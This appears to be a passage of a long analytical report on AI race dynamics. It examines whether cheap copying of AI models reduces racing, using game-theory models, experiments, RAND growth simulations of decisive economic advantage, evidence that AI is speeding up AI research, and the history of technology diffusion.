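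Hostile states may be a bad case, because a government that fears what its rival will do with advanced AI may not be much reassured by getting a copy a few months later. *e* would then fall only a little while Δ fell a lot.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity, and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 percent. If the capabilities are public, it is 42 percent, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes less care. With five teams and public capabilities, it rises to 67 percent. Cheap copying might well raise the risk in both ways, since it lets more teams compete and lets them learn a good deal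 about one another's systems.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled states competing over a dangerous military technology in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023). They found that information has two opposing effects, depending partly on whether the states discover that they are far apart. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. If copying makes small leads matter less, this result supports the view that copying calms a race.

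### Two states that can race or pause

Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that a hated rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let a disaster be much worse than losing. They model two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. They put the risk of disaster at 15 percent for a state that races, based on surveys of AI researchers, and at zero for one that pauses.

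A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely. *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. It depends on spillovers to the loser, hostility between the states, and how fast victory turns into military power, so copying is only one of several things that affect it. The other important variable is the gap in capability between the states.

The following simplified version shows how the gap and the winner's advantage interact. A catastrophe gives both states a payoff of −1.5 and can happen only if the winner raced. When the states are level, each wins half the time if both race or both pause, and a state that races while its rival pauses wins 90 percent of the time. When one state is far ahead, it wins 95 percent of the time if both race or both pause, 99 percent if only it races, and 80 percent if only the laggard races. Apart from the 15 percent risk of catastrophe,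 the figures are invented.

| | Winner's advantage of 1 | Winner's advantage of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One state far ahead | Leader pauses, laggard races; 3% risk of catastrophe | Both pause; no risk |
| States level | Both race; 15% risk | Either both pause, with no risk, or both race, with 15% risk |

When the two states are level and the winner's advantage is 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 if both pause. A state that races alone can expect 0.56, so pausing together isn't stable. Both end up racing, and each can expect only 0.2.

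With a winner's advantage of 0.2, each state gets a payoff of 0.9 if both pause. A state that races alone gets only 0.64, so neither wants to break the pause. But a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, which gives it 0.54, than by pausing, which gives it 0.51. A race can therefore start just because each side expects the other to race. Roussel and his co-authors call this situation a world of trust.

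Suppose copying lets a distant laggard catch up with the leader. If the winner's advantage stays at 1, the risk of catastrophe rises from 3 to 15 percent, much as Bostrom feared. If copying also reduces the winner's advantage to 0.2, the risk can fall to zero, provided that the two states trust each other. Copying is therefore most dangerous when it helps a follower catch up without making second place any better. A leaked training method might do this, since the follower would be closer to winning but would still have nothing useful if it lost.

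### Firms that share the danger

The models of competing firms published in 2026 predict how fast the firms will develop AI when a disaster would ruin them all. Most of these models leave out copying.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The model assumes that being first to AGI is enormously valuable, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). As the number of firms grows, they put more into speed and less into safety, and the chance of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number, all the firms keep racing even though each expects to lose by doing so.

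A firm can rationally join a race even when its expected payoff is negative, because staying out doesn't protect it from a catastrophe. Suppose other firms will build AGI anyway, with a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that means a loss of 100 for every firm. Staying out is then worth −20. Suppose also that joining doesn't change the risk and gives the firm a one-in-five chance of winning a prize of 50 if there is no catastrophe. Joining is then worth −12, so the firm joins. If copying cuts the prize to 5, joining is worth −19.2, and any cost of taking part above 0.8 would make the firm stay out. However, cheap copying might also increase the number of firms able to compete, which raises the danger in this model.

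In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance their technology at a steady rate until they decide to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The chance of disaster depends only on how far the leader has gone, so a follower that catches up adds no danger. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, competition pushes the leader at least as far as a monopolist would go, but no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen.

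The model doesn't include copying, but it is easy to add in a simple case. Suppose each month of development raises a firm's own profits by 3 percent and lowers its rival's by 2 percent. The monthly chance of disaster starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. Without copying, both firms continue until the chance of disaster reaches 3 percent, in month 30. If each firm immediately gets everything the other develops, a month's work still raises the developer's profits by 3 percent, but it also improves the rival, which lowers the developer's profits by 2 percent. The net gain is 1 percent, so both firms stop when the chance of disaster reaches 1 percent, in month 10.

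Fudenberg and Koh also show that if firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. This is because a firm that stops alone gains too little before its rival responds. Distrust can also keep both firms racing until disaster, if each thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models firms that can slow down or speed up at any time while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, they hold back without outside enforcement, and in between either outcome is possible. When restraint works, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and once the firms are level, both pause, as long as they are not too far ahead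 of safety research. This is a reply to Bostrom, because in this model close rivals can pause together if each fears disaster enough.

The model has no parameter for copying, but in it a longer delay before release makes breaking a pact more tempting. Since secrecy also prevents distillation, keeping AI models internal weakens the two things that might restrain a leader, the rival's ability to respond and its ability to copy.

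### When copying is complete

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models copying directly. In the model, three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Finishing early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one laboratory ruins all three.

Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total danger. A laboratory accepts another month only if *V* is at least

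*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize as a share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With Gan's figures the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. A body that set one pace for all three laboratories would accept the delay at only 0.25 percent, because delaying all of them together doesn't change who wins.

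Reducing the prize makes a large difference:

| Prize as a share of the total | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% |

Gan then supposes that every laboratory immediately publishes everything it learns about capability. In the model, this complete copying ends the race. The three laboratories share a single frontier, so none can get ahead. Each also has to take into account the whole danger that its research creates, because that research moves all three forward. They slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6 percent.

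Bostrom expected sharing to make the race fiercer, and Gan finds that it can stop the race. They differ because one of Bostrom's rivals can still pull ahead, even though they are close together, and none of Gan's can. Gan accepts that real publication falls short of this ideal because it is delayed, some research stays private, and foreign rivals can read the results too. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, so a copying lag of four months would still improve those odds by about 35 percent. That is much less than the two-and-a-half-fold improvement from a year's lead, but enough to preserve some incentive to race.

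Gan took the model's starting 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. The figures illustrate how the forces combine and are not forecasts. With a starting chance of 25 percent, competition for the prize explains less of the difference between racing and a common pace.

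### Copying that fades, and copying as payment

A follower can't overtake the leader by copying alone, because once it catches up there is nothing left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that progresses through its own research and by closing about a tenth of the remaining gap each month using ideas that spread from the leader. A follower six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader then stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because those ideas help less as the gap shrinks.

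This makes Bostrom's six-month pause look more feasible, although Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project's scenario and calculated the rate of spread from it. Gan then calculates how much the catch-up time depends on computing power. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. If both sides had paused for two years and the original follower then secretly resumed, it would need only 5.7 months, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A leader has some time if its rivals can only copy, but a rival with enough computing power can also use that time to do its own research.

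A leader could also share some of its discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, as in Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*. Money would not always work, because the leader might stop paying once the laggard was too far behind to respond. Shared technology keeps the laggard strong enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. The deal does not require perfect monitoring.

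Stafford and Trager find that when being first is very valuable, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A leader far ahead presumably has little to fear, and a rival close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. Cheap copying could make the deal harder to strike by bringing the laggard too close. It would also leave the leader with less to offer, because the laggard could already copy some of it without a deal.

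Most of these models also treat the amount of copying as fixed, but competitors can change it. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model firms that can disclose an intermediate breakthrough or keep it secret, and find that very large rewards for winning discourage disclosure. When the prize is large, there may therefore be little of the copying that is supposed to reduce it. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a competitor that chooses how much to distil from an established company's model, depending on that model's characteristics. The competitor saves on data and can undercut the original on price.

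Game models of this kind can show whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions and reveal effects that people overlook. They can't show how large the winner's advantage is, or whether governments and companies weigh risks as the models' players do, though experiments partly test the latter.

### People playing an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simple race in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won a prize, and tied players shared it.

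Choosing Unsafe more often raised a player's chance of suffering a setback if they won or tied the race. The experimenters set the maximum chance of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent in different races, and expected people to be more careful when it was higher.

The experimenters found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, the comparison they had registered in advance. Players' general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. Many players chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 percent.

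The clearest other pattern was that players responded to their opponents. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. There was weaker evidence that a player's position in the race also mattered. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

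The paper's title therefore states the finding rather strongly. If people do take more risks when they fall behind, the effect of copying is unclear. It would keep followers from falling far behind, which should make them more careful, but it would also take away the comfortable lead that seems to let leaders relax. The experiment can't settle this because players couldn't copy anything and the prize for finishing first never changed. Also, a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas a real AI disaster could hurt everyone.

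Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of how different strategies might spread through a population of players. It reproduced the broad pattern of the results, but fitted best when the players' behaviour was very noisy. Language models have since played the same game, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes their strategies as more extreme than people's. The results for people may therefore not carry over if companies or governments delegate such decisions to AI.

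*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports an experiment on ordinary patent races. Players put in the most effort when they were level, somewhat less when they were ahead and least when they were behind. This fits Bostrom's expectation that competition intensifies when rivals are close. Players who were behind acted differently from those in the AI race, perhaps because extra research cost them money, whereas in the AI race an Unsafe choice paid more immediately. Players also invested more in the round after they benefited from a rival's knowledge. Copying may have encouraged them to continue by making the next step easier.

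Few experiments have varied how easy imitation is, and their results don't all agree. Halbheer and colleagues found that players invested less in reducing their production costs when some of the benefit went to their competitors. Without such spillovers, players invested more than the amount that would have maximized the group's total profits. Copying pushed investment below that optimal amount in this experiment, as the theory of waiting games would suggest.

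Isaac and Reynolds (1988), in *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model*, varied the share of an invention's value that the inventor could keep. They describe the relation between this share and research spending as inverse, which would mean that people spent more when they could keep less. Most of the theory predicts the opposite, so the result is hard to use as evidence for either side.

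*Rational parasites* (2013) suggests how an innovator might keep investing despite being copied. When it meets the same imitators repeatedly, they may limit their copying so that investment still pays. The innovator may even invest more than it would with a patent, to keep the imitators satisfied, and the paper's experimental results were consistent with this. The argument depends on imitators valuing the innovator's future work more than a quick gain, which is less likely if they hope to overtake the innovator.

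Real companies may also respond less predictably than players do. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) asked firms how many of their competitors had adopted AI and robotics, then told a random half of the firms the true figures. Most firms had guessed much too low. The firms that were told the figures planned to use more robots, but the researchers found no significant effect on their plans for AI.

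## Growth simulations: does an early lead fade or compound?

After rivals start copying, a leader's advantage may shrink as they catch up, or it may grow, because a country with better AI can earn more, buy more hardware and improve its AI faster than its rivals can. If leads tend to grow, even a short lead could be worth racing for.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the American research organisation RAND, used a growth model to study whether an early lead fades or compounds. In the model, two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, compete after the arrival of AI that can do any job a human can. Sytsma says the leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead keeps widening on its own and the follower can no longer restore the balance. This advantage is in income, and Sytsma leaves open whether it would bring political or military power.

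### Three gaps and how they feed one another

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, *x*, is how much better the leader's technology is, including its AI. The deployment gap, *z*, is how much more the leader uses AI in its economy. The hardware gap, *h*, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI. All three are natural logarithms, so 0 means the blocs are level, 0.5 means the leader is ahead by 65 percent, and 4.6 means it is ahead by a factor of 100.

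Each year the gaps change by these amounts:

- technology: *φ* + *λ*₁*x* + *βz*
- deployment: *ξ* + *ρx* + *λ*₂*z* − *τ*(*z* − *h*)
- hardware: *ψ* + *μy* + *λ*₃*h*

The first term in each line is a head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps depend on one another. The leader learns how to improve its AI by using it widely (*β*), and better AI gets more use (*ρ*). The income gap, *y*, pays for more hardware (*μ*). The *τ* term applies only when *z* is larger than *h*, meaning the leader lacks the hardware to run all the AI it wants. It then learns only from the AI it can run.

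Each *λ* is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks if nothing else affects it. A negative value means the follower catches up. At −0.14, for example, the gap halves in about five years. Sytsma assumes that *λ*₂ and *λ*₃ are always negative, but lets *λ*₁ take either sign. A positive *λ*₁ means that better AI helps the leader build still better AI (recursive self-improvement) faster than the follower can copy it.

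If *λ*₁ is positive, the lead always grows in this model. It can also grow when *λ*₁ is negative, through what Sytsma calls a development flywheel. Where hardware is plentiful, this happens if

*βρ* > *λ*₁*λ*₂.

Suppose *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both −0.2 and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.5. The left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows even though each gap would close if left alone. If copying were much faster, so that the follower could halve the technology gap every six months, *λ*₁ would be −1.39, the right side would rise to 0.28, and the lead would fade.

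Where hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on more of it. If investment responds quickly, the condition is

*βμ* > *λ*₁(*λ*₃ + *μ*).

With *β* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.05, *λ*₃ = −0.2 and *λ*₁ = −0.15, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.0225, so the lead grows very slowly. Doubling the speed of technological catch-up, to *λ*₁ = −0.30, raises the right side to 0.045, and the lead fades. Copying software can therefore weaken an advantage based on hardware, because the hardware loop works partly by helping the leader learn.

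### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values picked at random from wide ranges. In half of them investment responded quickly to differences in productivity, and in the other half it responded slowly. The results after 20 years were:

| Length of head start | Lead fades (fast / slow investment) | 100-fold income gap, fast investment | 100-fold income gap, slow investment |
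|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% | 58% |

If two blocs start level, a 100-fold gap after 20 years means the leader's economy grew about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold. Most of these leads were small, with the leader about 30 percent richer on average.

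Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent had a positive *λ*₁. Nearly all the others reached it through the loop from income to hardware. The flywheel alone produced two of the 2,024 cases, mostly because leaders that started that way soon ran short of hardware.

The head start had little effect on whether a lead grew, but more on how far it had grown by year 20. Cheap copying could shorten the head start, but cutting it from 24 months to 3 reduced the share of 100-fold gaps only from 62 to 46 percent with fast investment, and from 58 to 39 percent with slow investment. If a lead compounds, a small one still grows large, only a few years later. Copying would reduce large gaps much more by keeping *λ*₁ below zero than by shortening the head start.

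### How much the ranges decide

The headline shares depend heavily on the range chosen for *λ*₁. Sytsma drew its value uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about 62 percent of the runs. A positive value guarantees that the lead grows, so the blocs could have drawn level in no more than about 38 percent of the runs.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive *λ*₁. By the published counts, 1,942 of those (roughly 78 percent) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5 percent) of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who accepts Sytsma's other ranges but thinks *λ*₁ has a one-in-five chance of being positive should expect a 100-fold gap about 20 percent of the time, instead of the 51 percent found across all runs. Someone who rules out a positive value should expect it about 5 percent of the time.

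Even at −0.30, the fastest copying Sytsma considers, the technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. Sytsma based this rate on studies of how quickly knowledge from ordinary research loses its value. If AI developers can match one another in months, the simulations leave out the case that matters most to people who think copying makes racing pointless.

Sytsma acknowledges how uncertain the inputs are and describes the results as scenarios that show which forces matter. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that nobody loses control of it. In a version where AI only partly replaces workers, a decisive advantage is still possible, but its timing changes.

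### Where copying enters

The upper end of the range for *λ*₁ comes from a calculation about software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in 2025 that better AI software has been doubling effective computing power about every six months. Effective computing power is the amount of computing older methods would need to get the same result. This corresponds to a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. They also estimated that automating AI research might multiply the pace by between 3 and 6. Sytsma turns these figures into a value for *λ*₁:

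*λ*₁ ≈ *θ* × *s* × (*m* − 1) × 1.4.

Here *m* is the speed-up from automating research, *s* is the share of software progress that matters for the wider economy's technology, and *θ* is the fraction of the leader's speed-up that remains an advantage after imitation and leaks. Sytsma sets *m* = 4, *s* = 0.5 and *θ* = 0.25, gets about 0.53, and rounds it to 0.5.

Cheap copying lowers *θ*. With the other two values unchanged, the effect is large:

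| Fraction of the speed-up that survives copying (*θ*) | *λ*₁ | Time for the technology gap to double, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.53 | 1.3 years |
| 10% | 0.21 | 3.3 years |
| 5% | 0.11 | 6.6 years |
| 1% | 0.02 | 33 years |
| 0 | 0 | never |

If followers copy everything immediately, *θ* is zero and self-improvement no longer widens the gap. Even at *θ* = 0.25, which assumes that three quarters of the speed-up leaks to followers, the gap doubles in little more than a year. Copying would strongly limit the gap only if followers got nearly all of the speed-up. Sytsma supports *s* with estimates that better algorithms account for roughly 40 to 60 percent of progress at the frontier, but offers no such evidence for *θ*, so the top of the range depends on a guess about copying.

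Using the formula to set *λ*₁ also creates a problem. If the leader's software improves at a constant four times the follower's rate, the logarithmic gap widens by the same amount every year. But in the model, *λ*₁ multiplies the existing gap, so the gap widens faster as it grows. Starting from 0.5, a gap that widened by 0.53 a year would reach 11 after 20 years, making the leader's technology about 60,000 times better than the follower's. With *λ*₁ at 0.5 and nothing else affecting the gap, it would reach about 11,000 in the same period, and the leader's technology would be better by a factor with nearly 4,800 digits. Sytsma notes that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap would end up very large but finite.

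A steady speed-up combined with steady copying also produces a finite gap. Without leaks, the leader's faster research would add 2.1 a year to the gap (0.5 × 3 × 1.4). If followers could halve the gap every six months, it would settle at about 1.5, leaving the leader's technology 4.5 times better. If halving it took a year, the leader would stay about 21 times ahead. On these assumptions, the lead levels off at a size that depends on how fast others copy.

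Copying a model also doesn't close the other two gaps. A country can catch up in the capabilities of its best models and still fall behind in the economic benefit it gets from them. A summary of the RAND study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, makes this point about DeepSeek's R1, which seemed to match the American frontier in January 2025.

### Acting late

Sytsma also tested whether either of two policies could still prevent a 100-fold gap if the follower waited to act until the leader was five times richer. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its building of new capacity. Ecosystem containment limits the leader's sales in other countries through measures such as technical standards and purchasing rules.

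| Policy, from its weakest to its strongest version | 100-fold gap avoided, *λ*₁ positive | 100-fold gap avoided, *λ*₁ negative |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 3% to 12% | 30% to 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | under 1% | 10% to 19% |

When self-improvement drove the lead, even the strongest denial delayed a 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Without self-improvement, the strongest denial usually prevented the gap, and it delayed the gap by about seven years in the few cases where it didn't. Leads without self-improvement also took longer to build, which gave the follower more time. Acting sooner generally worked better.

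These results support the view that a follower can't safely wait to see whether a lead will last. But the difference between the columns partly reflects how Sytsma defined the policies. The strongest denial lowers the leader's *λ*₁ by only 0.06, for example from 0.3 to 0.24. Better copying could have a much larger effect, since reducing *θ* from 25 to 10 percent lowers *λ*₁ by about 0.3. Neither policy covers this, because both are meant to slow the leader, not to help the follower imitate it.

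### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI 2027 scenario, argued in a 2019 essay that gradual progress could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. Sytsma cites the essay in support of this possibility. Kokotajlo started from the idea that AI might resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A 30-year lead might have been enough to dominate the world then, so a lead of four months to three years might be enough with AI.

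Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 10 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 10 a year, the leader is a year ahead. If research becomes ten times faster, the same 10 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead, and it needs 100 secret ideas to keep a one-year lead.

Kokotajlo compares two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp. The distance between them grows, but if the second car entered three seconds after the first, it stays three seconds behind. The same is true of AI projects if each keeps all its ideas secret. If instead 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, and the lead in time becomes much shorter. Kokotajlo concluded that his main argument had failed, and that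 widely shared progress makes a decisive advantage less likely. He still thought that a single company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to gain one.

A short copying lag is less reassuring if software progress accelerates, because the gap between leader and rival then widens unless copying speeds up as much. By Eth and Davidson's figures, better software doubles effective computing power about every six months, so a rival six months behind has half as much as the leader. If automated research shortened the doubling time to between one and two months, a rival with the same lag would have between an eighth and a sixty-fourth as much.

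### Could one country outgrow all the others?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considered how such a lead might spread to the whole economy. Economies have mostly grown at a fairly steady percentage rate, which keeps their relative sizes the same. With AGI, a country could use its output to make more workers (AI systems and robots), which would produce more output. Growth might then keep accelerating, and a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one.

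Davidson illustrates this with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output and *k* sets the pace. If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and *k* is 0.01 a year, their outputs are 4 and 1.3 after 25 years, 10 and 1.7 after 40, and 100 and 2 after 49. After 50 years the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so something has to slow its growth before then.

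The premise that AGI would greatly speed up growth is disputed. Davidson says most economists don't expect it to. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

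Even if growth accelerates, trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, which the United States and its allies already have together. A country that stopped trading would also lose essential supplies, such as the machines that print advanced chips. He thinks a leader might accept that loss if its economy was doubling every year or faster, because it would soon recover.

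Members of a winning coalition might also fear being left behind later. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a single country, whose government could prevent a breakaway, or a bloc united by a common ideology.

Davidson finds copying the strongest objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the world. Followers can imitate what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, at a large cost to them. Much of the new technology would also be made in other countries. For example, an American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, and both the factory and the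 robots would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably still outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

Kokotajlo disagreed in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He argued that people who take a foreign product apart work at human speed, even if the country that made it is advancing a hundred times faster than normal, so the product would be obsolete by the time they understood it. He also argued that leaks would become rarer once AI systems in a data centre had replaced the human researchers whom a spy could recruit. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because the copier starts with clues.

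Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if both sides had similarly capable AI, but he had in mind a follower whose AI was months behind during a very fast takeoff. Davidson thought it plausible that such a follower would be too slow, but expected it to get nearly equal AI once the burst of software progress ended. If building robots and factories then took many years, it could still catch up. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the economy that mattered by then. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how quickly factories can multiply, which the cost of copying software doesn't settle.

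Access to the leader's AI also matters. If several American companies compete to sell it, a German firm can probably use it to copy American products. If a single company controlled the AI and had developed the products itself, it would have a strong reason to refuse the German firm access.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A positive *λ*₁ requires AI to speed up the research that produces better AI, and there is now some direct evidence that it does. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times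 as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and only 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

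Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It therefore seems to believe that rivals could copy some of what makes its research faster, and that this is worth keeping secret. In the RAND model's terms, Anthropic is trying to raise *θ*.

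If *m* is, very roughly, 2 and the other values are Sytsma's, *λ*₁ is about 0.18, a third of the top value, and the logarithmic gap doubles in about four years. If *m* is 1.4, METR's lower figure, *λ*₁ is 0.07 and doubling takes about ten years. Both results depend on the whole speed-up being an advantage over rivals. If a rival's research has accelerated just as much, the leader gains nothing from this term.

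Other leading companies do report substantial automation. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its agents had completed an estimated 46 percent of staff-assigned research tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March. These were tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

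Google DeepMind gave a more sceptical account in October, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company found no significant speed-up in its overall progress. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When one of its models scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and organisational investment. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The October finding is stronger evidence than Kavukcuoglu's interview remark because it rests on a measured index of capability, though it may already be out of date.

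AI could write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that other work can become the bottleneck, though some of his colleagues disagree. If researchers spend half their time coding and half on tasks that AI can't help with, and progress needs both in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double their output.

The evidence fits a moderate speed-up at several companies better than a runaway lead at one. That weakens the case for a large positive *λ*₁ between the leading American companies, but it is less informative about countries whose developers have weaker AI or less hardware. A general speed-up also means that the same delay leaves a rival further behind. If everyone's research moves twice as fast, a rival that takes four months to copy a model falls as far behind as one that took eight months before.

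## History: how long earlier technologies took to spread

In Sytsma's simulations, whether a lead fades depends largely on how fast followers catch up. Nobody knows how fast that would be for advanced AI, but economists have a similar measure for older technologies, which is how long they took to spread.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

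### Having a technology and using it

A country can have a technology for decades without using much of it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured when 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries separately from how much each country used them. For each country, they traced a curve of a technology's use over time, for example the number of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy. A late start shifts the curve to the right, which gives the adoption lag, and persistently low use shifts it down, which gives what they call the intensity of use.

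| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Lag at the fast end (10th percentile) | Lag at the slow end (90th percentile) | Intensity of use, average country (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-spinning machines | 1779 | 130 | 58 | 171 | 83% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 16 | 71 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 6 | 65 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 17 | 55% |
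| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 47% |

The average lag for the 25 technologies was 42 years. Spinning machines took more than a century to reach the average country, which then used them almost as intensively as Western countries did. The internet arrived within six years, but the average country used it less than half as intensively as Western countries, even after allowing for differences in income. Over the two centuries, the difference in lags between poor and rich countries narrowed, while the difference in how intensively they used the technologies widened.

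Western countries were on average 1.9 times as rich as the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times as rich in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in how late technologies arrived and how intensively they were used would by themselves have produced about three quarters of that increase. Late arrival caused much of the increase in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use caused much of it in the twentieth.

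The copying lag (*L* in the earlier worked example) has shrunk a great deal since 1800, but the lasting edge (*d*) has not. Cheap copying mostly shortens *L*, so a country that downloads a model the day it is released may still get far less out of it than one whose firms have reorganised their work around such models.

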